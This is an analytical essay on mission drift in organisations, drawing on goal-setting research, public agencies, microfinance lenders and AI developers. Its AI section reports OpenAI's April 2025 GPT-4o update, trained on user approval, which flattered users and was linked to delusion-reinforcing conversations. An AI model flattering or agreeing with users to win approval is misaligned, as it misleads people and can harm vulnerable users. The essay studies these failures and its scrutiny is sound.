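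This is good evidence that a vague instruction weakens effort. But most of the experiments measured performance only on the targeted task, so they could not detect damage to anything else. In *Goals Gone Wild* (2009), Lisa Ordóñez, Maurice Schweitzer and colleagues argued that specific targets narrow people's attention, encourage cheating and make them take bad risks. In one experiment they cite, students corrected a text with errors in both grammar and content. Those told to correct the grammar missed more content errors than those told only to do their best. In another, players of a word game who fell just short of a target were especially likely to overstate their scores, whether or not money was at stake.

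Ordóñez and colleagues also drew on business cases, including one from the American retailer Sears. In the early 1990s Sears set its car repair staff a sales target of $147 an hour, and the staff overcharged customers and made unnecessary repairs.

Locke and Latham replied the same year in *Has Goal Setting Gone Wild, or Have Its Attackers Abandoned Good Scholarship?* They accused the critics of relying on anecdotes and neglecting a much larger body of research. They blamed the harm on badly chosen goals and weak controls, which a competent manager can correct. If staff neglect quality, for example, the manager can set a goal for quality too.

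Locke and Latham are right that a handful of scandals can't show how often targets backfire. But their remedy requires someone to notice what the target leaves out and write a goal for it. Sears could have checked whether the repairs were necessary, but an AI developer that sets a target for user numbers can't add an equally specific one for benefit to humanity. The critics' argument is therefore stronger for AI missions than for car repairs.

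A purpose can also be clear without containing a number. In *A (Blurry) Vision of the Future*, Carton, Murphy and Clark (2014) put 186 full-time employees into 62 online teams of three and asked them to design a toy. Some teams read that the company's toys "will be enjoyed by all of our customers", and others read that they "will make wide-eyed kids laugh and proud parents smile". Each team worked once with a single company value, such as integrity, and once with nine. Seven children then scored the designs from 0 to 100. The vivid sentence raised scores by about 16 points when teams had one value, but made no significant difference when they had nine.

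Carton and colleagues found a similar pattern in Californian hospitals. They collected vision statements from 151 hospitals and had data on heart attack patients for 92 of them. Among hospitals that listed few values, those with vivid visions had fewer patients return within 30 days. The difference was about two patients per hospital each year. It disappeared at five values, and the average hospital listed 4.9. The hospitals may also have differed in ways that the study's many statistical controls missed.

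The toy experiment can separate cause from effect, but the vivid sentence mentioned children, and children judged the toys, so it may have given teams a useful hint about their audience. Carton and colleagues checked for this and found no sign that participants took the sentence as a narrower instruction. Their explanation, that vivid words help a team share a goal and so coordinate, has weaker support. The correlations between sharing a goal, coordinating and designing a good toy were all below 0.1.

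The experiment provides evidence about vagueness and breadth, not about whether a mission should be measurable, because participants rated the two visions as equally specific. A mission to help everyone in every way resembles the abstract vision with nine values, and making it vivid may do little good unless the company also reduces the number of values. This doesn't conflict with the advice to use several measures, because a company can measure one purpose in five ways.

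Leaders seldom write vivid visions. The hospitals' statements contained about sixteen abstract words for every word that evoked an image. According to Knowledge at Wharton, Carton and a co-author say this is because people think about the distant future mostly in abstract terms. If so, sincere people looking decades ahead may write a phrase such as "benefit all of humanity" without intending to avoid commitments, although Kerr's account of official goals might suggest that intention.

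### Would a board behave the same way?

The experiments best support the last of the four premises in the argument about drift, that priorities can shift without anyone deciding to abandon the mission. Some of the factory workers let quality slip within a day, although nobody had told them to care less about it.

The experiments are less helpful for testing the premise that organisations reward what they can count. Hong and colleagues imposed the bonus themselves, so they could not test whether the factories would have chosen it. Employers in Fehr and Schmidt's experiment could choose, and four out of five decided not to pay for the measurable task alone. That is evidence against the premise, at least where an employer can see the work that the contract leaves out. The experimenters also built the lack of feedback from the mission into their designs. In the studies of wilful ignorance, people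 sometimes turned down free feedback.

A board has advantages that these participants lacked. The factory bonus lasted a day, and the workers could expect it to end before anyone traced a faulty clock. Over several years, the firm would have learned about the problem from returned goods. Fehr and Schmidt expect voluntary bonuses to work better between people who keep dealing with each other, but their players met only once. Directors also set the rewards and can change them, and any one of them can ask for a test result that the others would prefer not to see. But these advantages depend on bad results coming back to the company, and harm to outsiders may not come back.

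Drift could also worsen over time. An experiment keeps the same participants throughout, but a company hires, promotes and dismisses people every year. If it promotes managers who meet their commercial targets and dismisses those who miss them, its priorities can change even if no one in it changes theirs.

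## Have charities, public agencies and social enterprises drifted because their goals were vague?

Researchers can follow real organisations for years, unlike in laboratory experiments, but the organisations' missions are not randomly assigned. To support the argument about AI developers, a field study has to show that an organisation's priorities moved away from its purpose and that a clearer purpose would have kept them closer. Studies of public agencies have mostly measured vagueness but not drift, and studies of lenders to the poor have looked for drift without measuring how vague the lenders' goals were.

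### Goal ambiguity in American agencies

Political scientists had claimed for decades that government agencies have unusually vague goals, but few had tried to measure this. Chun and Rainey (2005), in *Goal ambiguity in US Federal Agencies*, divided ambiguity into four kinds and used public documents to measure each one.

| Kind of ambiguity | What it leaves open | Measure |
|---|---|---|
| Mission comprehension | What the mission statement means | How hard the statement is to read |
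| Directive | What staff should do | How many rules the agency issues relative to the laws it administers |
| Evaluative | How to judge progress | Share of performance indicators that are subjective or count workload instead of results |
| Priority | Which goals come first | Number of long-term goals and annual targets |

Evaluative ambiguity roughly means that a goal can't be measured, and priority ambiguity roughly means that it is broad. In *Goal ambiguity and organizational performance in US Federal agencies*, published the same year, Chun and Rainey compared the four measures of goal ambiguity with a 2000 survey in which federal employees rated their own agencies. Agencies with more directive or evaluative ambiguity scored worse on managerial effectiveness, customer service, productivity and quality of work. Agencies with more priority ambiguity scored worse on managerial effectiveness.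 Chun and Rainey reported no such link for mission comprehension ambiguity.

Readability is a poor test of whether a mission is vague, because the formula counts only long words and long sentences. It would rate "Do good for all" as easy enough for a small child, although nobody could say what the phrase requires, and a mission that is hard to read can still be precise. Results based on the formula are therefore weak evidence that the wording of a mission hardly matters as long as somebody can measure progress.

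The survey also doesn't show drift. It was carried out only once, so it can't show whether an agency's priorities changed, and an unproductive agency may still be faithful to its mission. The causation could also run the other way, since a badly run agency may write poor performance indicators.

Politics could explain both the ambiguity and the poor performance. Chun and Rainey found that every kind of ambiguity except mission comprehension was related to an agency's age, its regulatory role and the share of its funding that came from government. Lee (2006), in *The Political Environment of Public Organizations*, found less ambiguity in agencies with legal protection from political pressure. Legislators who can't agree may write a vague law and then interfere with the agency that carries it out. In that case, a clearer mission statement would not stop the interference.

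Later studies looked at how ambiguity affects employees. Jung and Rainey (2011), in *Organizational goal characteristics and public duty motivation in U.S. federal agencies*, measured ambiguity from the White House budget office's assessments of agencies' programmes, and used a separate survey that asked employees whether a sense of public duty motivated them to do a good job. This motivation was weaker where goals were more ambiguous. *Organizational goal ambiguity and job satisfaction in the public sector* found that job satisfaction was also lower where goals were more ambiguous, and this time the kinds of ambiguity linked to the difference included ambiguity in the mission itself.

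In the multitask model, only a manager's own commitment to the mission sustains mission effort against commercial rewards. If vague goals weaken that commitment, they could cause drift even when the rewards stay the same. But the surveys show only that vague goals and weaker commitment occur together, and political neglect of an agency might cause both. Rainey and Jung, in *A conceptual framework for analysis of goal ambiguity in public organizations*, add that scholars have observed both good and bad effects of ambiguity.

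### Lenders to the poor

Microfinance institutions make very small loans, often without collateral, to people ordinary banks turn away. Many began as charities and later came under pressure to cover their own costs. A loan of $1,000 takes only slightly more staff time than a loan of $100 and earns more interest, so a lender that needs money has a reason to look for richer clients. Mission drift in microfinance usually means this shift toward richer clients.

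Lending small sums to very poor people is a clearer purpose than benefiting humanity. Researchers can roughly track whether lenders keep to it through average loan size, assuming that poorer people borrow less. If these lenders drifted anyway, then drift doesn't require a vague mission.

*Financial Performance and Outreach* (Cull, Demirgüç-Kunt and Morduch, 2007) examined 124 lenders in 49 countries, grouped by how they lend. Some make ordinary loans to individuals. Others lend to small groups whose members are responsible for each other's loans, or to village banks, which are larger groups that partly run themselves.

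| | Individual lenders | Small-group lenders | Village banks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average loan | $1,220 | $431 | $149 |
| Share of clients who are women | 46% | 75% | 88% |
| Average return on assets | 1% | −5% | −8% |

The lenders with the poorest clients lost the most money. Among lenders that made loans to individuals, however, those that covered their costs made smaller loans and served more women than those that did not. The larger lenders, and to some extent the older ones, made bigger loans. This pattern suggests that growth carries a greater risk of drift than profit does.

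Cull and colleagues had only one observation per lender, mostly from 2002, and they concede that such data are "not ideal" for studying drift. An old lender with large loans may have made them that size from the start. They also point out that a lender drifts when it recruits richer newcomers or favours the richer clients it already has, but not when its first clients prosper and come back to borrow more. Average loan size can't distinguish drift from that kind of success.

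*Microfinance mission drift?* (Mersland and Strøm, 2010) uses data from 1998 to 2008 on 379 lenders in 74 countries, with several years of data for each. The average loan did not grow as lenders got older, even though income per person in developing countries nearly doubled over the period. Group lending and rural lending became more common. The only sign of drift in these averages was that lenders reported a weaker preference for women.

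Opposing pressures lie behind the averages. Lenders that earned more profit per client made larger loans, but so did lenders with higher costs per client, and the link with costs was stronger. Mersland and Strøm conclude that lenders became more efficient, which offset the effect of higher profits on loan size. They recommend that the industry worry less about commercialisation and more about costs.

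This is the best evidence in the field against general drift, but it has gaps. The lenders had all paid for a rating, mainly to attract outside funding, so the sample leaves out lenders that never sought it. Mersland and Strøm acknowledge that lenders with small loans may also have joined the sample late and pulled the average down. They recorded each lender's main market and lending method as fixed, so a lender that left the villages for the city would not show up in those data. Part of the link between profit and loan size is also arithmetic, since a lender that keeps 5 percent of every loan earns $5 on a loan of $100 and $25 on a loan of $500. Mersland and Strøm used statistical methods to allow for this kind of mutual dependence, but they described the country data behind part of the correction as generally weak.

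### When larger loans are not drift

Armendáriz and Szafarz (2011), in *On mission drift in microfinance institutions*, argue that studies of loan size may be unable to detect drift. Average loan size rises when a lender takes on richer clients, whether it has lost interest in poor clients or is using the profits to pay for loans to poorer ones.

In the model, a lender with a fixed budget tries to serve as many people as it can, but gives each poor client a weight of 1 and each better-off client a weight between 0 and 1. Suppose the budget is $1 million, a poor client costs $100 to serve and a better-off client has a weight of 0.5.

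| Net cost of a better-off client | What the lender does | Why |
|---|---|---|
| $60 | Serves 10,000 poor clients | 16,667 better-off clients would count as only 8,333 |
| $40 | Serves 25,000 better-off clients | They count as 12,500, more than 10,000 poor clients |
| −$20 (a profit) | Serves both | Every five better-off clients pay for one more poor client |

At $40 the lender stops lending to the poor entirely, although it still values a poor client twice as much as a better-off one and no investor has told it to change. At −$20 it also takes on better-off clients, and the poor gain from it. A donor would have to count the poor clients to tell these cases apart.

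A vague mission doesn't specify the weight. A lender that promises to serve "people without bank accounts" could set it at 1, while one that promises to reduce poverty should set it near 0. With a weight of 0.25, the lender in the example would keep lending to the poor even at $40. A clearer mission could therefore prevent drift if the lender kept to it, but the size of the effect depends on costs, since at $60 either weight leads to the same decision.

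Armendáriz and Szafarz also listed the stated missions of the ten largest microfinance institutions, which allows something close to a comparison of clear and vague missions. Four named poverty reduction as their main purpose, and their loans averaged about $175 in 2007. The other six had aims such as creating "development opportunities" or leading the market, and their loans averaged $1,065. Regional differences in income weaken this as evidence for clear missions. The four were all in Asia, while three of the other six were in Latin America, where incomes are much higher. As a share of income per person, average loans in 2006 were about 25 percent for the four and 35 percent for the six. Among the Asian lenders alone, the figures were roughly 24 percent and 28 percent.

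The gap between individual organisations can be even smaller. BRAC, a Bangladeshi organisation that fights poverty, illiteracy and disease, made loans averaging $188. Loans from India's Spandana, which aimed to be a leading provider of financial services, averaged $199.

### The Compartamos flotation

The best-known accusation of drift in microfinance concerns Compartamos, a Mexican lender that began in 1990 as a charity serving poor women, mostly in the countryside. It became a for-profit company in 2000 and a bank in 2006. On 20 April 2007 its owners sold about 30 percent of its shares to the public for some $450 million, having paid about $6 million for their entire holding. *In microfinance, can greed be good?* (Star Tribune, 2008) reports that the lender's pursuit of profit troubled people including Muhammad Yunus, who shared the 2006 Nobel peace prize with the bank he founded for the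 poor in Bangladesh.

The fullest account comes from CGAP (2007), a donor-funded microfinance body that had given Compartamos $2 million. Compartamos earned interest of about 86 percent a year on its loans in 2005, when the median for lenders worldwide was 31 percent. Sales tax raised the cost to borrowers above 100 percent. The high cost of administering small loans in Mexico explains much of the interest rate, but CGAP calculated that Compartamos could have charged 68 percent and still earned the normal return for a Mexican bank.

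Compartamos's average loan rose from $127 in 1999 to $440 in 2006, which critics took as a sign that it had abandoned the poorest. CGAP doubted this, because when Compartamos raised its limit on first loans, nearly all its clients immediately chose the largest amount on offer. The earlier loans had therefore reflected the lender's caution rather than the clients' needs. Even in 2005, its loans were tiny relative to Mexican incomes. CGAP said it would want to see branches moving to richer neighbourhoods before it concluded that Compartamos had abandoned its clients.

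If Compartamos drifted, it was probably in what it charged its clients, not in whom it served. Loan size would not show that kind of drift.

Compartamos's purpose was not especially vague. Its leaders wanted to bring credit to a million poor Mexican women as soon as possible, which specifies a group, a number and, loosely, a deadline. After an inflation crisis in 1995, they kept interest rates high to pay for growth. CGAP thinks this was defensible while Compartamos was a charity, because every peso of profit would eventually help poor Mexicans. After 2000, the same policy also enriched shareholders. The number of borrowers then grew by 46 percent a year, up from 24 percent, and reached 616,000 by the end of 2006.

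The mission had no rule for choosing between the interests of current borrowers, future borrowers and shareholders. CGAP admits that its own grant set no limits on interest rates or profits. It had assumed that the founders' motives, or competition, would keep both reasonable. It also says that a formal limit would probably have been inappropriate or impractical.

Dependence on investors doesn't fully explain the high rates either. Three organisations with a public purpose owned two-thirds of the shares before the sale: the original charity, the American nonprofit ACCION and the World Bank's investment arm. They had the votes to demand lower rates. CGAP considers the question of why they didn't more troubling than most others about the company. It also believes Compartamos could have raised more money from socially minded investors, who had more to lend than good lenders could use. The company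 preferred ordinary commercial investors because it wanted to prove that microfinance was real banking.

The high rates also benefited investors, who earned an average return on equity of 53 percent a year over seven years, according to NextBillion's *Compartamos*. The company kept more than 80 percent of its profits to fund growth, but CGAP points out that the owners didn't need dividends to collect their gains once they could sell their shares.

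Defenders of the sale point out that about five-eighths of the money went to the three public-purpose owners, and that the charity planned to spend its share on health and nutrition for poor Mexicans. MFTransparency's *What do IPOs bring to microfinance* reports that ACCION's share paid for a consumer protection campaign and new lenders in Nigeria, Ghana and elsewhere. *Microfinance Meets the Market* (Cull, Demirgüç-Kunt and Morduch, 2009) describes supporters' hope that private investment would free the industry from its dependence on donors. Whether Compartamos drifted therefore depends partly on whether one counts the borrowers who paid the interest or all the people the proceeds helped.

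Compartamos's share price rose 22 percent on its first day of trading, but evidence about its borrowers took eight years. For *Microcredit Impacts*, Angelucci, Karlan and Zinman (2015) randomly chose where Compartamos would expand its group lending, at an annual interest rate of 110 percent, and surveyed more than 16,000 households. After an average of 27 months, they found no transformative effect on any of 37 outcomes, including income, spending and well-being, and no strong evidence that the loans had harmed particular groups of people, though some estimates were imprecise. The argument about AI developers depends on this kind of delay between commercial news and social results.

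### Why social results are harder to account for

Alnoor Ebrahim, Julie Battilana and Johanna Mair discuss organisations like Compartamos in *The Governance of Social Enterprises* (2014). A social enterprise sells something in order to pursue a social purpose, so it must answer to several groups of people for both its financial and its social performance. Auditors check its finances against accounting rules, and the results are in money, so an investor can compare them with any other company's. Social results have no such standard. A lender that raises women's incomes and a bakery that trains former prisoners can't measure their success in the same unit, and each can choose the figures that make it look best.

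Beneficiaries also tend to have less power than funders. Investors can sell their shares and lenders can demand repayment, but a trainee at the bakery can do little if the training gets worse.

Ebrahim, Battilana and Mair separate enterprises whose customers are also their beneficiaries from those that sell to one group to help another. Compartamos is the first type, and it risks overcharging the people it means to help. The bakery is the second type, and it could focus so much on selling bread that it neglects its trainees. AI developers face both dangers, because the humanity they promise to benefit includes their paying users as well as people who lose work to their products or never use them.

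The paper makes an argument about governance without testing it, so it doesn't show how often such enterprises drift. But it does offer a reason they might drift even with a clear mission. Even if everyone understands what the bakery is for, its profits will be easier to compare with other enterprises' results than its trainees' progress will.

*Anchors Aweigh* (2019), by Matthew Grimes, Trenton Williams and Eric Zhao, questions the idea of drift. It notes that most writers treat drift as a failure, while other research holds that organisations must change course to survive. A soup kitchen that starts teaching job skills looks inconsistent to a donor who gave money for food, but it may have learned that its visitors need jobs more than meals. The paper argues that drift lies partly in how outsiders perceive an organisation's actions, and that managers have to decide whether to reverse a change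 or explain it.

Not every difference between what an organisation does today and what it wrote at its founding is drift, but managers can also use this point as an excuse. If the organisation's purpose is precise, outsiders can check whether a change served it. A soup kitchen that promised to reduce hunger in one town can show whether fewer people there go hungry. If it promised only to "help the community", its managers can call any change an adaptation, and neither they nor their critics can prove whether it is one.

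### Companies with a clear purpose

In *Corporate Purpose and Financial Performance* (2019), Claudine Gartenberg, Andrea Prat and George Serafeim used about 500,000 survey responses from workers at ordinary American companies to measure how strongly employees felt that their work had meaning beyond a job. This sense of purpose alone had no relation to financial results. Companies had better accounting results and stock returns in later years when employees reported both a strong purpose and clear direction and expectations from management. The pattern came from middle managers and professional staff, not from senior executives or hourly workers.

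The result fits the experimental finding that vivid purposes helped only when teams had few values to consider. It also suggests that a sincere purpose needn't cost a company money. But the outcome was financial, so the study can't show that any company served its purpose. A drug company could inspire its staff with talk of saving lives, direct them clearly toward its most profitable medicines and do very well on every measure in the study. The study also measured the clarity of management rather than of the mission, and executives with a vague mission can still give precise instructions, which may well be about sales.

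### Vagueness, funders and growth

Vague wording, dependence on funders and growth tend to occur together, so it is hard to know which of them causes drift. Federal agencies with ambiguous goals also answer to politicians who control their budgets. Compartamos already charged high interest rates before it took on private shareholders in 2000 and began to grow almost twice as fast. Its purpose stayed much the same throughout, so a change of wording can't explain what happened. That purpose had lacked a rule about prices from the start, but the omission may have mattered only once shareholders could profit from it.

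Comparing organisations of the same size with similar funders would not fully solve the problem. A vague mission may appeal to more funders because each can read their own aims into it, and their money then pays for growth. If so, vagueness does some of its harm through growth, and a comparison of equal-sized organisations will miss that part of the effect. But researchers who ignore size will blame vagueness for the effects of growth that had other causes.

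A better test would vary only the wording. In the 1990s, a donor such as CGAP could have randomly chosen which of its new lenders had to accept a ceiling on interest rates, then compared what the two groups charged ten years later.

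## Do AI developers steer by users and revenue when these conflict with the mission?

Researchers can't randomly assign missions to AI developers, so the evidence comes from individual decisions. A decision is useful as evidence if users or revenue conflicted with the mission and there is enough testimony to show why the company chose as it did. The best-documented case is an update to ChatGPT that OpenAI released in April 2025 and withdrew within days.

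### The ChatGPT update of April 2025

OpenAI came to count its users more closely after it launched ChatGPT. For *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) interviewed more than 40 current and former employees for the New York Times. They report that in early 2023, a few months after the launch, OpenAI hired an audience measurement company to track how many people used ChatGPT each hour, day, week and month. Nick Turley, who now runs ChatGPT, recalls that this was controversial. Researchers were used to judging their work by how impressive a demonstration was, and asked why it would matter whether anyone used the product. By April 2025, the daily or weekly rate at which users returned had become an important measure.

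The timing fits the prediction that a laboratory will drift from its mission only after it has something to sell. But OpenAI was also hiring thousands of people, many from technology companies that try to hold users' attention, so it gained user and revenue figures at the same time as staff who were used to basing decisions on them.

The update changed GPT-4o, ChatGPT's default model at the time. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how. During training, the model writes answers, the company scores them on qualities such as accuracy, safety and whether users like them, and the model becomes more likely to produce high-scoring answers. For this update, OpenAI added a score based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened the influence of the main score, which had limited the model's sycophancy,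 its tendency to flatter and agree with users.

Engineers made many versions of the update and kept the few that did best on tests of intelligence and safety. They then ran A/B tests, giving different versions to different users and comparing the results. According to four employees, users preferred a version that staff called HH and were more likely to return to it daily.

The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone also tried HH by hand and thought it felt off. OpenAI's managers overruled the team, but accounts differ on how specific its warning was. Three employees told the Times that the team set up a chat channel to discuss HH's sycophancy. OpenAI says its testers did not explicitly flag sycophancy, and that some were more worried about tone and style.

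OpenAI says it had to decide whether to hold back an update with good results "based only on the subjective flags of the expert testers". It chose to launch, a decision it later called "the wrong call", and finished the release on Friday 25 April. Users soon complained of absurd flattery. OpenAI changed the model's instructions on Sunday night and began restoring an earlier version on Monday.

OpenAI trained the model to win users' approval, then treated A/B tests that partly measured that approval as evidence that the model was good. A model trained to please people will probably do well in a test of whether it pleases them, so the A/B tests were a poor check on the training.

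The case supports the premise that organisations favour what they can count, but only partly supports the premise that they get no timely feedback on their mission. The testers gave their warning before the launch, but the developer went ahead because the warning was a judgement and the evidence for launching was a set of numbers.

The vague mission was probably not to blame, because OpenAI's Model Spec, its published guide to how its models should behave, already explicitly discouraged sycophancy. Sycophancy could also be measured. Anthropic had built a test for it in 2022, and OpenAI was working on its own but had not yet made it part of the launch process. Without a measure of whether the model followed this fairly clear rule, OpenAI gave more weight to what it did measure.

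It is also unclear whether HH would have been good for business. In its first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI admitted that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and promised to give more weight to users' long-term satisfaction. Long-term satisfaction may be a better guide to what customers want, but measuring it would still miss the harm to someone who is satisfied with a chatbot that encourages a delusion.

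### From the rollback to "Code Orange"

The version OpenAI restored, called GG, was also sycophantic. Altman acknowledged on social media that "the last couple of" updates had been sycophantic. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that OpenAI did not return to an earlier version because GG had improved ChatGPT's mathematics, science and coding. GG therefore remained the default for hundreds of millions of people.

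The Times found nearly 50 people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine of them went to hospital and three died. HH was available for only a few days, so it can't explain crises that developed over weeks or months. Reporters looking for such cases also can't establish how common they are, or what would have happened to the same people without a chatbot.

OpenAI already had some evidence of its own from autumn 2024, when its researchers and a team at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology surveyed more than 4,000 users and followed 981 people for a month. On average, the people who used ChatGPT most had the worst mental and social outcomes. Heavy use may not have caused the harm, since lonely or distressed people may use ChatGPT more. But the finding makes the number of visits a weaker proxy for benefit, because some of the most frequent visitors may be benefiting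 least. In its account of the April update, OpenAI said that it did not yet use its research on emotional reliance in deciding on launches.

In August 2025 OpenAI made GPT-5 the default model. It flattered users less and challenged delusions. Psychiatrists at Stanford who tested it with Common Sense Media, which reviews media for families, found it better at recognising mental health problems, though it still missed harmful patterns that built up over long conversations. OpenAI told the Times that it had since made its safeguards more reliable in long conversations. It also added reminders to take breaks and alerts for parents whose children indicate plans to harm themselves.

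Some of these changes probably reduced use, so OpenAI did accept a commercial cost for safety. It also had legal reasons to make them. The parents of Adam Raine, a teenager who killed himself after discussing suicide with ChatGPT, sued OpenAI that August, and by November the company faced five wrongful death lawsuits.

Some users found the new model cold. In October Turley declared a "Code Orange", telling staff that OpenAI faced "the greatest competitive pressure we've ever seen" and that the safer model wasn't connecting with users. His message, which four employees described to the Times, linked to a memo whose goals included raising the number of daily users by 5 percent, or at least 10 million people, by the end of the year. That month Altman announced that OpenAI had been able to "mitigate the serious mental health issues". Customers could now choose a friendlier personality, and OpenAI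 planned to allow adults to have erotic conversations. The company had banned developers from using its models for adult content in 2021, after its staff grew worried about people becoming dependent on a companion app called Replika.

OpenAI replied that its aim is "healthy engagement" and that it watches whether people return, because this shows that ChatGPT is useful. It also said a new council of outside experts would consider how erotica might affect users' well-being. The reply has some force, since a safe model can't protect people who have left it for a less careful rival. But a count of daily users doesn't distinguish a student who returns to finish an essay from someone who can no longer stop using ChatGPT. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report only one of the memo's goals, and the other goals may have addressed this difference.

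The two decisions fit different explanations. In April, managers seem to have taken the numbers as evidence of a better product, which is close to unintended drift. In October, a senior executive named a competitive threat and set a target in response. A clearer mission might have helped in April by prompting someone to test for flattery, but it would not have removed the competition behind the October decision.

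OpenAI has not said how much better HH did on return rates, or how much revenue it expected from the difference. The published accounts don't establish whether anyone mentioned the mission when deciding to launch HH, or whether the October target later changed a decision about safety.

### Three companies with different structures

One company's mistakes may reflect its managers more than its mission. Lévesque's comparison of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, written for the AI Now Institute, which researches AI in the public interest, is a broader test. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, and its Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT), whose trustees have no financial stake in the company, elects a majority of its board. OpenAI has changed its legal form twice, so its conduct can also be compared over time.

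Lévesque compares each company's legal structure with what the company did. Google, an ordinary for-profit corporation, serves as a rough baseline. If a public benefit purpose or a trust restrained commercial decisions, OpenAI and Anthropic should behave differently from Google, which has neither. Lévesque concludes that all three favour financial interest, which suggests that neither the purpose nor the trust restrains them. In *Coming Soon*, which introduces the study, Lévesque (2026) argues that structures meant to balance public benefit and financial interest cannot withstand financial pressure, and that stock market listings will increase that pressure.

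The study's more cautious conclusion is that corporate structure alone does not make a company put its mission first. A few clear failures are enough to establish this, so it is easier to support than the claim that companies always put money ahead of their mission, which a single clear exception would refute.

A researcher comparing conduct also has to assume what the mission required in each case. The phrase "benefit all of humanity" doesn't settle this, so the researcher has to rely on their own view of what counts as a benefit. Someone who thinks wide access to AI benefits humanity could count the "Code Orange" target as service to the mission, while someone worried about dependence would count it as a betrayal.

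The sample may also exaggerate the influence of money. Outsiders see the products a company launches but seldom those it cancels for safety reasons. Only developers that attract enormous investment become leading AI companies, so one that often turned money down would probably not be among the three.

Their structures may also differ less in practice than on paper. Anthropic plans to give 50.1 percent of the votes on most shareholder matters to a company that Anthropic's founders control, although the trustees will still choose most of the directors. Mowshowitz concludes from the same filing that the founders and employees together can overrule the Trust. The founders and employees have a large financial interest in the company, although they may also care most about its mission.

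### Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon

Anthropic's refusal of a demand from the American military is the clearest exception to the claim that AI developers always choose revenue over their mission. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) draws its account of the events from a court opinion. Anthropic had loosened its terms for national security customers, but still banned them from using Claude for "lethal autonomous warfare" and "mass surveillance of Americans". In January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the secretary of war, ordered his department to require that AI suppliers permit any lawful use. On 24 February he gave Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, three days to agree. Anthropic refused on 26 February.

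President Trump then said he had directed every federal agency to stop using the company's technology. In March Hegseth declared Claude a "supply chain risk", and his department ordered it removed from military systems within 180 days.

AiSeek's *Anthropic Seeks En Banc Review* (2026) puts Anthropic's Pentagon contract at $200 million. That is about 0.6 percent of the $33.2 billion in revenue that Anthropic reported for the first nine months of 2026, so the contract alone was a small sacrifice. Anthropic risked much more by also putting at stake its business with the rest of the government and with every defence contractor that might have to drop Claude. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* that the company has warned investors that the dispute could cause "significant reputational harm" however it ends, and that customers may delay or forgo purchases.

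The government argues that relying on Claude endangered national security. A district court largely sided with Anthropic in August, ruling that the government had retaliated against it and violated its right to free speech. In September an appeal court upheld the designation by two votes to one, with the majority finding "ample support" for the department's conclusion. Anthropic has asked the full court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors. The Pentagon declined to comment on the petition, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (2026), Morse expects the court to rehear the case, so how much Anthropic will ultimately lose is still uncertain.

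Anthropic's refusal is good evidence that a developer will sometimes risk substantial revenue for a stated principle. It may also have been good marketing to customers who distrust the government and to engineers who would not work on autonomous weapons. But Anthropic could not have been sure of that in February, when it had a few days to decide and had to consider the president's power.

Anthropic's refusal is weaker evidence against gradual drift. Hegseth's demand concerned two named uses and came with a deadline, so everyone at Anthropic knew they were choosing between a principle and a customer. The managers who approved HH, by contrast, could do so without thinking they were giving anything up. A company could refuse the Pentagon and still drift through many product decisions in which nobody notices a conflict.

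Slowing the development of its best models would also cost Anthropic far more than one contract. Mowshowitz reads its filing as saying that it will slow down only if the rest of the industry does, and thinks the company is understating to investors how much it would give up for safety. A prospectus is written to sell shares, so the filing may understate what the founders would do for safety.

### Superstakeholders

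The main alternative to the vague-mission explanation concerns who stands to profit. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* (2025), a chapter in the Harvard Law Review, takes its title from Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales's theory of "amoral drift", the tendency of publicly traded companies to drop their social commitments even when many shareholders would like to keep them.

Suppose a company avoids polluting a river, and a bidder offers to buy it and make more money by polluting. A small shareholder would gain $100 by selling, but would give up $5,000 to avoid being responsible for the pollution. If the shareholder's decision has only a one in a thousand chance of settling the outcome, avoiding responsibility is worth only about $5 to them, so they sell. Thousands of others reason the same way, and the bidder wins. Directors who want to keep control of the company may therefore start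 polluting before any bidder appears. Many directors also believe, wrongly in Hart and Zingales's view, that the law requires them to maximise shareholders' returns.

The usual remedy is to take power away from shareholders, and OpenAI and Anthropic both did so. The chapter argues that they guarded against the wrong people. Neither company was listed, so neither had many small shareholders to fear. But both needed scarce engineers and huge amounts of computing power. Young companies seldom have enough cash for these, and banks won't lend it to them, so OpenAI and Anthropic paid partly in shares or other claims on future profit.

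This created what the chapter calls superstakeholders, employees and suppliers who have a large claim on future profit and can also cripple the company by leaving. A salaried employee has reason to prefer a cautious employer, since they could lose their job if a gamble fails, while the gains from a successful one would mostly go to others. Shares give the employee part of those gains. AI engineers also have less to fear from failure because other companies are eager to hire them.

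The chapter applies this to November 2023, when the board of OpenAI's nonprofit fired Altman. The board had no shareholders and no duty to make a profit, so on paper it was unusually free to put the mission first. Employees threatened to leave in large numbers, and Microsoft, which had invested billions in OpenAI and supplied its computing power, promised them all jobs. Altman returned within days, and most of the directors who had fired him soon left. Employees had been expecting to sell some of their shares, and outside investors were considering whether to value those shares at zero. A sale three months later valued the company at $80 billion, up from $29 billion the year before.

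The chapter says it "can only speculate" about why this happened. Employees may have been loyal to Altman, angry at a decision the board barely explained, or convinced that the company's collapse would be bad for the mission. Their shares also gave them a financial motive, but that doesn't show they acted on it.

If the theory is right, voting control matters less than it seems. Anthropic's business partners mostly hold non-voting shares, but that would do little to limit the influence of a partner whose computers the company can't operate without.

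### What would separate the two explanations

Superstakeholders and vague missions could both cause drift, and each could make the other worse. A mission that fits almost any decision lets people with shares argue, perhaps sincerely, that the profitable choice is also the right one. But the two explanations sometimes lead to different predictions.

| | The mission clearly rules out one option | The mission fits either option |
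|---|---|---|
| Staff and suppliers could lose a lot | Vagueness: the mission can win. Superstakeholders: profit wins | Both: profit wins |
| Staff and suppliers could lose little | Both: the mission can win | Vagueness: the measured goal wins. Superstakeholders: the mission can win |

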